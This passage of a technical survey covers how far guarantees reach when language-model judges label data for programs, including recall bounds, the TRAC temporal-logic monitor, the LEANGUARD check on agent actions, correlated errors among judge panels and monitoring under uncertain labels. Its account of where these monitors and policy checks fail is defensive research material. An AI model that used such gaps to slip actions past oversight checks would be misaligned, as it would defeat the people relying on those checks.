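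Kim derives a bound that connects the two kinds of accuracy. For a single filter, it is

true recall ≥ ρ − (missed + false) / (true matches)

where ρ is the plan's recall relative to the strong model, and "missed" and "false" count the strong model's own errors. Suppose 1,000 complaints really report an injury, and the strong model misses 50 of them and wrongly adds 100 others. A plan with a guaranteed recall of 0.9 relative to the model then has a true recall of at least 0.9 − 0.15 = 0.75.

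After a join, each error counts once for every row it affects. If the retailer's strong model wrongly rejects only the review with 100 orders, and 142 orders should be in the result, the amount to subtract from the recall guarantee is 100/142 ≈ 0.70. A recall of 0.95 relative to the model then guarantees a true recall of only 0.95 − 0.70 = 0.25.

### What a guarantee about truth would cost

The company can have its staff label the sample, then set the thresholds from their labels, so that the targets refer to human judgment. But the strong model still decides the complaints between the thresholds, and if it makes too many mistakes, no thresholds will meet the targets. Sanmartino and colleagues tried human labels on 15 queries. The plans that Stretto predicted would meet the targets usually did. If it found no such plan, it did not run the query, and the user had to lower the targets or supply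 a better model.

Staff could also check the precision of a finished result by reading 100 randomly chosen complaints from those the plan returned. If at most four are wrong, they can be 95% confident that precision is at least 0.9, because a sample from a result with precision 0.9 would contain so few errors only about 2% of the time.

Recall takes more work to check, because staff have to find injuries without the program's help. They need at least 29 real injuries, all of which the plan returned (0.9²⁹ ≈ 0.047). If 10% of complaints report an injury, this takes about 290 readings, or roughly five hours at one minute each. By the union bound, both conclusions then hold with at least 90% confidence. Statistical correction can reduce the number of labels needed, and in Kim's simulations 100 labels removed the bias in an overconfident model's estimated precision. But if only one complaint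 in 1,000 reports an injury, the table contains about ten, and staff would have to read nearly all 10,000 complaints to establish the plan's recall.

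## What can be proved about the logic built on uncertain predicates?

A guarantee for a database query compares a plan that uses less compute with a reference procedure. A proof about a program's logic instead depends on the *labelling function*, which maps a raw input to the set of predicates that hold of it. Most such proofs show that the conclusion follows if the labelling function is correct. In a hybrid program, the judge model computes this function, and the proof doesn't show that the model's labels are correct.

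Some conclusions hold without that condition. In the complaint sorter, each of the eight possible combinations of answers leads to exactly one outcome, so every complaint gets exactly one outcome even if the judge answers at random. The proof only requires the judge to return true or false, which a type can enforce.

No such proof exists for "every real injury gets escalated". That conclusion follows only if, for every complaint about a real injury, the judge finds that the text reports an injury and that the injury is not hypothetical. The judge can be wrong about other complaints. Even a judge that found a real injury in every complaint would meet the condition, though staff would then have to handle all the complaints.

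The logic also lets the company calculate a limit on missed injuries from the judge's error rates. If the judge fails to detect 3% of real injuries and calls 2% of them hypothetical, then by the union bound at most 5% of real injuries go unescalated, however the errors overlap. The company still has to measure both error rates on real complaints.

*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) proves a conditional theorem, checked by computer. Its program compares each action that an AI agent proposes, such as changing a customer's order, with a formal policy. For every policy and every history of earlier events, the program allows an action only if the policy permits it. The agent therefore can't break the policy, provided that the program's observations are accurate and every consequential action passes through the program. The program takes facts, such as who placed an order, from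 trusted records. If a judge model supplied them instead, the theorem would still hold, but the accuracy condition would be much harder to meet.

### Rules about the order of events

Many rules concern a sequence of events. For example, a company might want its support chatbot to give an injured customer safety advice before offering her money. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith, 2026) presents TRAC, a method for checking such rules in which a language model labels the events and an exact procedure checks their order.

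They write the rules in *linear temporal logic*, which adds a few operators to "and", "or" and "not". □*p* means that *p* is true at every step from now on, and ◇*p* that it is true now or at some later step. *p* U *q* means that *q* becomes true at some point and *p* is true at every step until then. The company's rule is

□(injury → (¬offer U advice))

In words, whenever the customer reports an injury, the chatbot makes no offer until it has given advice.

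TRAC evaluates the formula by *progression*. After each step, it rewrites the formula into what the rest of the log must satisfy. A predicate such as "offer" becomes true or false according to the labels, and the two operators in the rule follow these equations:

prg(□φ) = prg(φ) ∧ □φ

prg(φ U ψ) = prg(ψ) ∨ (prg(φ) ∧ (φ U ψ))

The table applies them to a short conversation.

| Step | Message | True predicates | What the rest must satisfy |
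|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer asks about her guarantee | none | The rule |
| 2 | She writes that the kettle's handle came off and burned her hand | injury | ¬offer U advice, and the rule |
| 3 | The chatbot asks for the order number | none | ¬offer U advice, and the rule |
| 4 | The chatbot offers 10 dollars off her next purchase | offer | False |

At step 2, "injury" is true, so the part after the arrow must hold. The chatbot has not yet given advice or made an offer, so the second equation carries the obligation to the next step. At step 4 there is still no advice and "¬offer" is false, so the equation gives false ∨ (false ∧ …), which is false, and TRAC reports a violation. If the chatbot had told the customer at step 3 to cool the burn under running water, the obligation would have ended there and the offer would have been allowed.

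There are three possible verdicts: violated, satisfied, and neither yet. The soundness theorem states that, if the labelling function never assigns a wrong predicate and never omits a relevant one, then

- after "violated", no continuation of the log can satisfy the formula
- after "satisfied", no continuation can violate it.

The theorem covers every formula of the logic and every finite log, but it doesn't guarantee a definite verdict whenever one is possible. For example, no log can satisfy the contradictory rule "the chatbot makes an offer at some point and never makes an offer", or ◇offer ∧ □¬offer. Yet until an offer occurs, progression keeps returning the same formula and TRAC keeps reporting "neither yet". Alamdari and colleagues cite earlier work for the claim that such cases are rare in real specifications.

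A more practical limit is that no finite log can violate a rule such as "every injury eventually gets a reply", because the reply might still come. The company would have to add a deadline.

### Small labellers against large judges

Alamdari and colleagues tested TRAC on logs from language-model agents in three simulated settings. The agents delivered 20 packages by truck, prepared a meal in a text game, and used a thermometer in a virtual laboratory. They had to follow rules, such as delivering package 2 before package 1 or examining an item immediately after taking it, but sometimes broke them.

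In one approach, a language model read the log and the rules in plain words and reported the violations itself. In the other, a language model only labelled the events, and TRAC used the labels to find violations. TRAC had the highest F1 scores in all three settings. With small models as labellers, it matched or beat the largest models judging alone, including Gemini 2.5 Pro.

The large models seem to have struggled mainly with keeping track of the order of events. Giving them the correct labels for every step did not reliably improve their scores. In a separate test, models had to say whether event A was ever followed by event B in a made-up log. Smaller models began to fail when the two events were about ten steps apart and eventually dropped to near chance. Frontier models handled this rule well at distances of up to 1,000 steps, but they showed the same decline with a rule that allowed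 16 different sequences of events.

The audits took their correct answers from TRAC itself, run on perfect labels. This favours TRAC, because a judge that read an ambiguous rule differently from the formula counted as wrong. The models in the audits are also old. Current ones would probably make fewer mistakes, and they could write a short program to check the order, which would divide the work the same way TRAC does.

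The theorem's condition did not hold in any of the three settings. Labels were 98–99% accurate in the laboratory, 87–99% in the kitchen and 77–79% for the trucks. A larger model didn't help with the trucks, where the six labellers ranged from a model with 7 billion parameters to Gemini 2.5 Pro. Some of the truck rules depend on whether a storage area is free, and a labeller may not be able to tell this from the description of a single action.

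The formula also has to mean the same thing as the rule. The company's formula requires the advice to come eventually, but the English rule doesn't require it if the customer leaves and the chatbot never makes an offer. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) reports a benchmark on which only 24.8–34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language kept the original meaning. That is one benchmark in a different formal language, and newer models may do better. Alamdari and colleagues wrote the kitchen and laboratory formulas by hand.

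### How errors add up

Other programs, like the robot planner, may need many answers to be right at once. If the judge gets each of 20 answers right 95% of the time, independently of the others, all 20 are right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). To get all 20 right 95% of the time, the judge would need to be about 99.7% accurate on each.

Judge errors matter even more in long logs. Suppose the rule is that the chatbot never insults a customer, and the judge wrongly reports an insult at 1% of steps. Over 200 steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is 87% (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰), and a single false alarm makes the basic version of TRAC report a permanent violation. Keeping the chance of any false alarm in the log below 5% would require a false-alarm rate of about 1 in 3,900 steps. Alamdari and colleagues therefore used a version in the audits that restarts after each verdict, so that one mistake doesn't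 determine the result for the rest of the log.

Not every wrong label changes a verdict, however. The kettle conversation has four steps and three predicates, which makes 12 labels. Changing any one of them has the following effect:

| Wrong label | Effect on the verdict | Number of labels |
|---|---|---|
| "Injury" at step 2; "advice" at step 2, 3 or 4; "offer" at step 4 | TRAC misses the violation | 5 |
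| "Offer" at step 2 or 3 | TRAC reports the violation too early | 2 |
| Any other | None | 5 |

If each label independently has a 5% chance of being wrong, all 12 are right 54% of the time, but TRAC finds the violation at least 77% of the time (0.95⁵) because it needs only those five labels to be right. This may help explain how TRAC could do well on the truck logs with so many wrong labels.

A reviewer can also use the formula to decide what to check. TRAC stores the steps at which the formula changed, here steps 2 and 4, as evidence for its verdict. To confirm the violation, the reviewer should also read step 3, in case the labeller missed advice there.

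These calculations assume independent errors, and the results can be very different if the judge's mistakes tend to occur together. Suppose the judge gets half its answers wrong on the 10% of complaints that are badly translated and makes no mistakes on the rest. Its accuracy is still 95%, but all 20 answers are right for 90% of complaints instead of 36%. Similarly, the false reports of insults might all come from the 2% of conversations that contain jokes, where the judge errs at half the steps. The error rate per step is still 1%, but only 2% of conversations have a false alarm instead of 87%.

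The company therefore can't use the accuracy of single answers to predict how often the whole program will be right. It has to test the program on complete complaints or conversations. Clustered errors are also a problem because customers whose complaints are badly translated would get almost no correct decisions.

### Why more votes may not help

Asking the same model several times and taking the majority answer removes the random part of the error but not the model's tendency to be wrong about certain texts. Suppose the model is right with probability 0.9 on 90% of complaints and with probability 0.1 on the others. A single answer is right 82% of the time. A majority of nine answers is right about 90% of the time, and more votes cannot raise this above 90%, because the majority is almost always wrong on the remaining complaints.

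Asking different models helps less than one might expect. If *k* judges' errors have an average correlation of ρ, the panel provides about as much information as

*n*ₑ = *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)ρ)

independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. Their errors had a correlation of 0.39, so the nine were worth 9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) ≈ 2.2 independent judges. With this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth no more than 2.6.

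The majority vote of the nine-judge panel was right on 72.0% of items, compared with 71.8% for the best single model, Qwen3-32B. Simulated judges with the same individual error patterns but independent votes reached about 94%. When all nine judges agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas independent judges of the same quality would have been right more than 99.9% of the time when unanimous.

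Kohli defined the right answer as the majority view of 100 people and deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" are probably reasonable readings of unclear sentences. But grouping the items by how much people disagreed explained only 6.8% of the panel's shortfall with three groups and 13.5% with ten, so disagreement doesn't seem to be the main cause of the shortfall.

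More accurate models can have even more strongly correlated errors. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026), GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 chose the better of two responses. The models were right 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which makes the three worth 1.4 independent judges. Their majority vote was right 93.3% of the time, compared with about 98% for three independent judges of the same accuracy.

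Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company. Adding five small open models to a panel of six frontier models raised its value from 1.9 to 3.8 independent judges, because the two groups made different mistakes. But the larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, less than the three frontier models achieved on their own, so independent errors are useful only if the judges are also accurate.

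High confidence doesn't identify the shared mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) collected the most confident errors of a cheaper kind of judge and gave the same cases to language models. The language models repeated the wrong answer in 242 of 252 verdicts (96%), compared with about 50% expected from their usual behavior. So even if several models agree that a customer was not injured, the condition of a soundness theorem may still be false. A human-labelled sample is better evidence of whether the condition holds.

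### Monitors that allow for doubt

*Runtime verification* means checking a running system's events against a formula. Engineers used it on machines long before language models existed. Because sensors also make mistakes, several methods allow for imperfect observations. These methods differ in what they assume about the errors and in what they return.

One approach assumes known error rates. *Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2021) starts from a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often a classifier gives each answer for each true state. It combines this table with the system's rules for acting on the answers to compute the probability that the system will satisfy a formula. Suppose a customer mentions her burn in three messages and the judge independently overlooks each mention with probability 0.1. If the company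 escalates after any yes, the probability of escalation is 1 − 0.1³ = 99.9%.

This calculation treats the judge's errors on different messages as independent. If the customer uses the same unusual word for her injury every time, the judge may overlook all three mentions, and the true probability could be closer to 90%. The error rates must also come from similar texts and the same version of the judge.

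Other monitors don't need error rates, but they do need a way to mark an observation as uncertain. The monitor in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* (2026) keeps a *belief set* of all the states that fit the observations so far, and checks whether the property holds in all of them. Suppose the customer writes at step 2 that the kettle "got" her hand, and the judge answers "unclear" when asked whether she was injured. The monitor then tracks two versions of the conversation, one with an injury and one without. After the offer at step 4, only the version with an injury breaks the rule, so the monitor can't report a definite violation. If the chatbot had given advice at step 3, neither version would break the rule, so the unclear answer wouldn't matter.

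This method never gives a wrong verdict as long as the correct answer is among the possibilities it keeps. A confident wrong answer from the judge removes the correct one, so the method depends on the judge marking doubtful cases as uncertain.

Assumptions about a system can resolve some of the uncertainty. *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions* (Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez, 2022) treats missing or imprecise values as unknowns in a formula and lets users add such assumptions. For example, if a smudged letter mentions no injury and the amount claimed could be anywhere from 400 to 700 dollars, the complaint sorter can't determine whether to review or close the complaint. If the company knows that nobody claims less than the product's price of 550 dollars, the claim must exceed 500 dollars and the complaint goes to review. The paper applies the method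 to car emissions tests and heart-rate monitoring.

*A Formal Framework for Noisy Runtime Verification* (Ferguson, Logan and Standefer, 2026) also makes no assumptions about error rates. It describes noise as repeating a log entry, losing one, swapping two neighbouring entries or replacing one with another, and examines which properties are immune to each kind. "The customer reports an injury at some point" is immune to repeated entries, but "the chatbot makes at least two offers" is not, because a single offer could be logged twice.

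When a judge model makes a mistake, it records a wrong label in place of the right one, which is the hardest kind of error to withstand. If any number of entries may be wrong, the true log could be any log of the same length, so nothing can be proved from the labels. Some conclusions can be proved if the number of errors is limited. For example, if the log shows three offers at different steps and at most one entry is wrong, the chatbot made at least two offers. Nobody can guarantee such a limit for a judge model, though tests can make it more or less plausible.

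Some monitors deal with uncertainty about the future instead. *Runtime Verification for LTL in Stochastic Systems* (2025) describes a monitor that returns a prediction with a confidence score, which could help with rules such as "every injury eventually gets a reply". The paper assumes that the system behaves randomly but that the labels are exact, so it doesn't address wrong answers from a judge.

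### Reasoning with contradictory answers

When a judge answers each question separately, its answers can contradict each other. In classical logic, anything follows from a contradiction, so a program that reasoned from such answers could prove any claim, true or false. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) uses a *paraconsistent* logic, in which a contradiction doesn't imply every claim.

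In one approach, the model is asked two questions about each basic statement: whether it can verify the statement and whether it can refute it. If it can do both, its knowledge is contradictory, and if it can do neither, its knowledge is incomplete. In one example, the model could neither verify nor refute that America was discovered in 1492, because that depends on who counts as the discoverer.

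The logic remains sound and complete, which means its rules derive everything that follows from the model's answers and nothing else. The proof works because a logic takes the truth values of its basic statements as given by an *interpretation*, and the model's answers can serve as one. The values must stay the same throughout the reasoning, so the system stores each answer and reuses it.

Allen and colleagues applied the method to 228 statements about medicines and 712 more that followed from them. The method found 92 contradictions, including an inference that opioids are not addictive, and none spread to unrelated statements. On two sets of factual questions, asking both ways raised F1 by about 6 percentage points over asking once. Part of this gain may come from skipping difficult questions, because the system declined to answer when the model's replies were contradictory or uncertain.

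### Collecting evidence in a lattice

In *Agentic Interpretation*, Mitchell and Wang (2026) also record support and refutation separately, but for questions where the relevant facts have to be found first. Their example is a program that handles payment requests. It relies on two outside components whose source code is unavailable, one to parse the request and another to verify its signature. Judging whether the program is safe requires documentation and security warnings, which an ordinary program analyser can't read.

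The method, *agentic interpretation*, divides the question into smaller claims. A language model looks for evidence for and against each claim and rates each side as none, weak or strong. The nine possible pairs of ratings form a *lattice*, an ordered set in which any two elements have a least upper bound, their *join*. The join takes the stronger rating on each side. For example, joining (weak, none) with (none, strong) gives (weak, strong), which means weak evidence for the claim and strong evidence against it.

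The table shows how three of the seven claims develop in Mitchell and Wang's invented example. Each pair lists support first and refutation second.

| Stage | The parser is safe | The components together let only safe data through | The program meets its security goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| After a general review | weak, none | none, weak | none, weak |
| After a targeted search | weak, strong | none, weak | none, weak |
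| At the end | weak, strong | none, strong | none, strong |

The general review finds nothing wrong with the parser, but it shows that the payment code never checks its data and so relies entirely on the parser and the signature check. The model therefore reviews the parser again with a narrower question and finds a warning about a known flaw. This warning changes the ratings of the other two claims.

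The process must end, because ratings can only rise. Each side of a claim can rise at most twice, from none to weak and from weak to strong, so seven claims allow at most 28 rises. The program schedules further checks only after a rise, and the example stops after 11 of them. The general proof also requires that the number of claims is limited, that claims are never withdrawn, and that model calls always finish. It doesn't assume that the answers are good, so the process ends even if the model rates the evidence at random.

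Soundness would require much more. Mitchell and Wang borrow the lattice from *abstract interpretation*, an established method in which a lattice element describes the program's possible states, such as "*x* lies between 0 and 10". A soundness theorem guarantees that every run stays within that description. In agentic interpretation, an element describes only the evidence a model has recorded. "Strong refutation" means that the model found evidence that it rated as decisive, but the claim could still be true.

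The final ratings may also depend on the order of the checks. Classical methods reach the same result in any order if each step is deterministic and *monotone*, meaning that adding information to the input never lowers the result. Steps that use a language model are not guaranteed to have either property. For example, if the warning had turned up during the general review, the model's later questions might have been different.

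Because ratings never fall, a mistaken "strong" also stays in place. Mitchell and Wang suggest allowing a fixed number of corrections, or resetting doubtful ratings and starting another round. Either change needs its own limit so that the process still ends.

They also propose recording how trustworthy each piece of evidence is, on a scale from a model's unsupported opinion to a finding that a person or an exact tool has checked. A simple join would combine strong support from a model's opinion and weak support from a checked source into "strong, checked", which the evidence doesn't justify. To avoid this, they propose storing the strongest evidence separately for each level of trust.

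An analyst can audit the result by following the final rating back through the claims to the documents behind them. If the warning about the parser concerns a different version, the analyst can see which ratings relied on it. *SoK* (Kekatos, Nestoridis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term *warrant* for an independently checkable record, separate from the verdict, of what a system guaranteed and on what grounds. Agentic interpretation records the grounds but guarantees only that the process ends.

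Mitchell and Wang published the method as work in progress, without an implementation or experiments, and no one seems to have evaluated it since. It is therefore unknown whether the method finds more real flaws than asking a current model to review the whole program. A fair comparison would use programs with known flaws and give both approaches the same access to documents and the same number of model calls.
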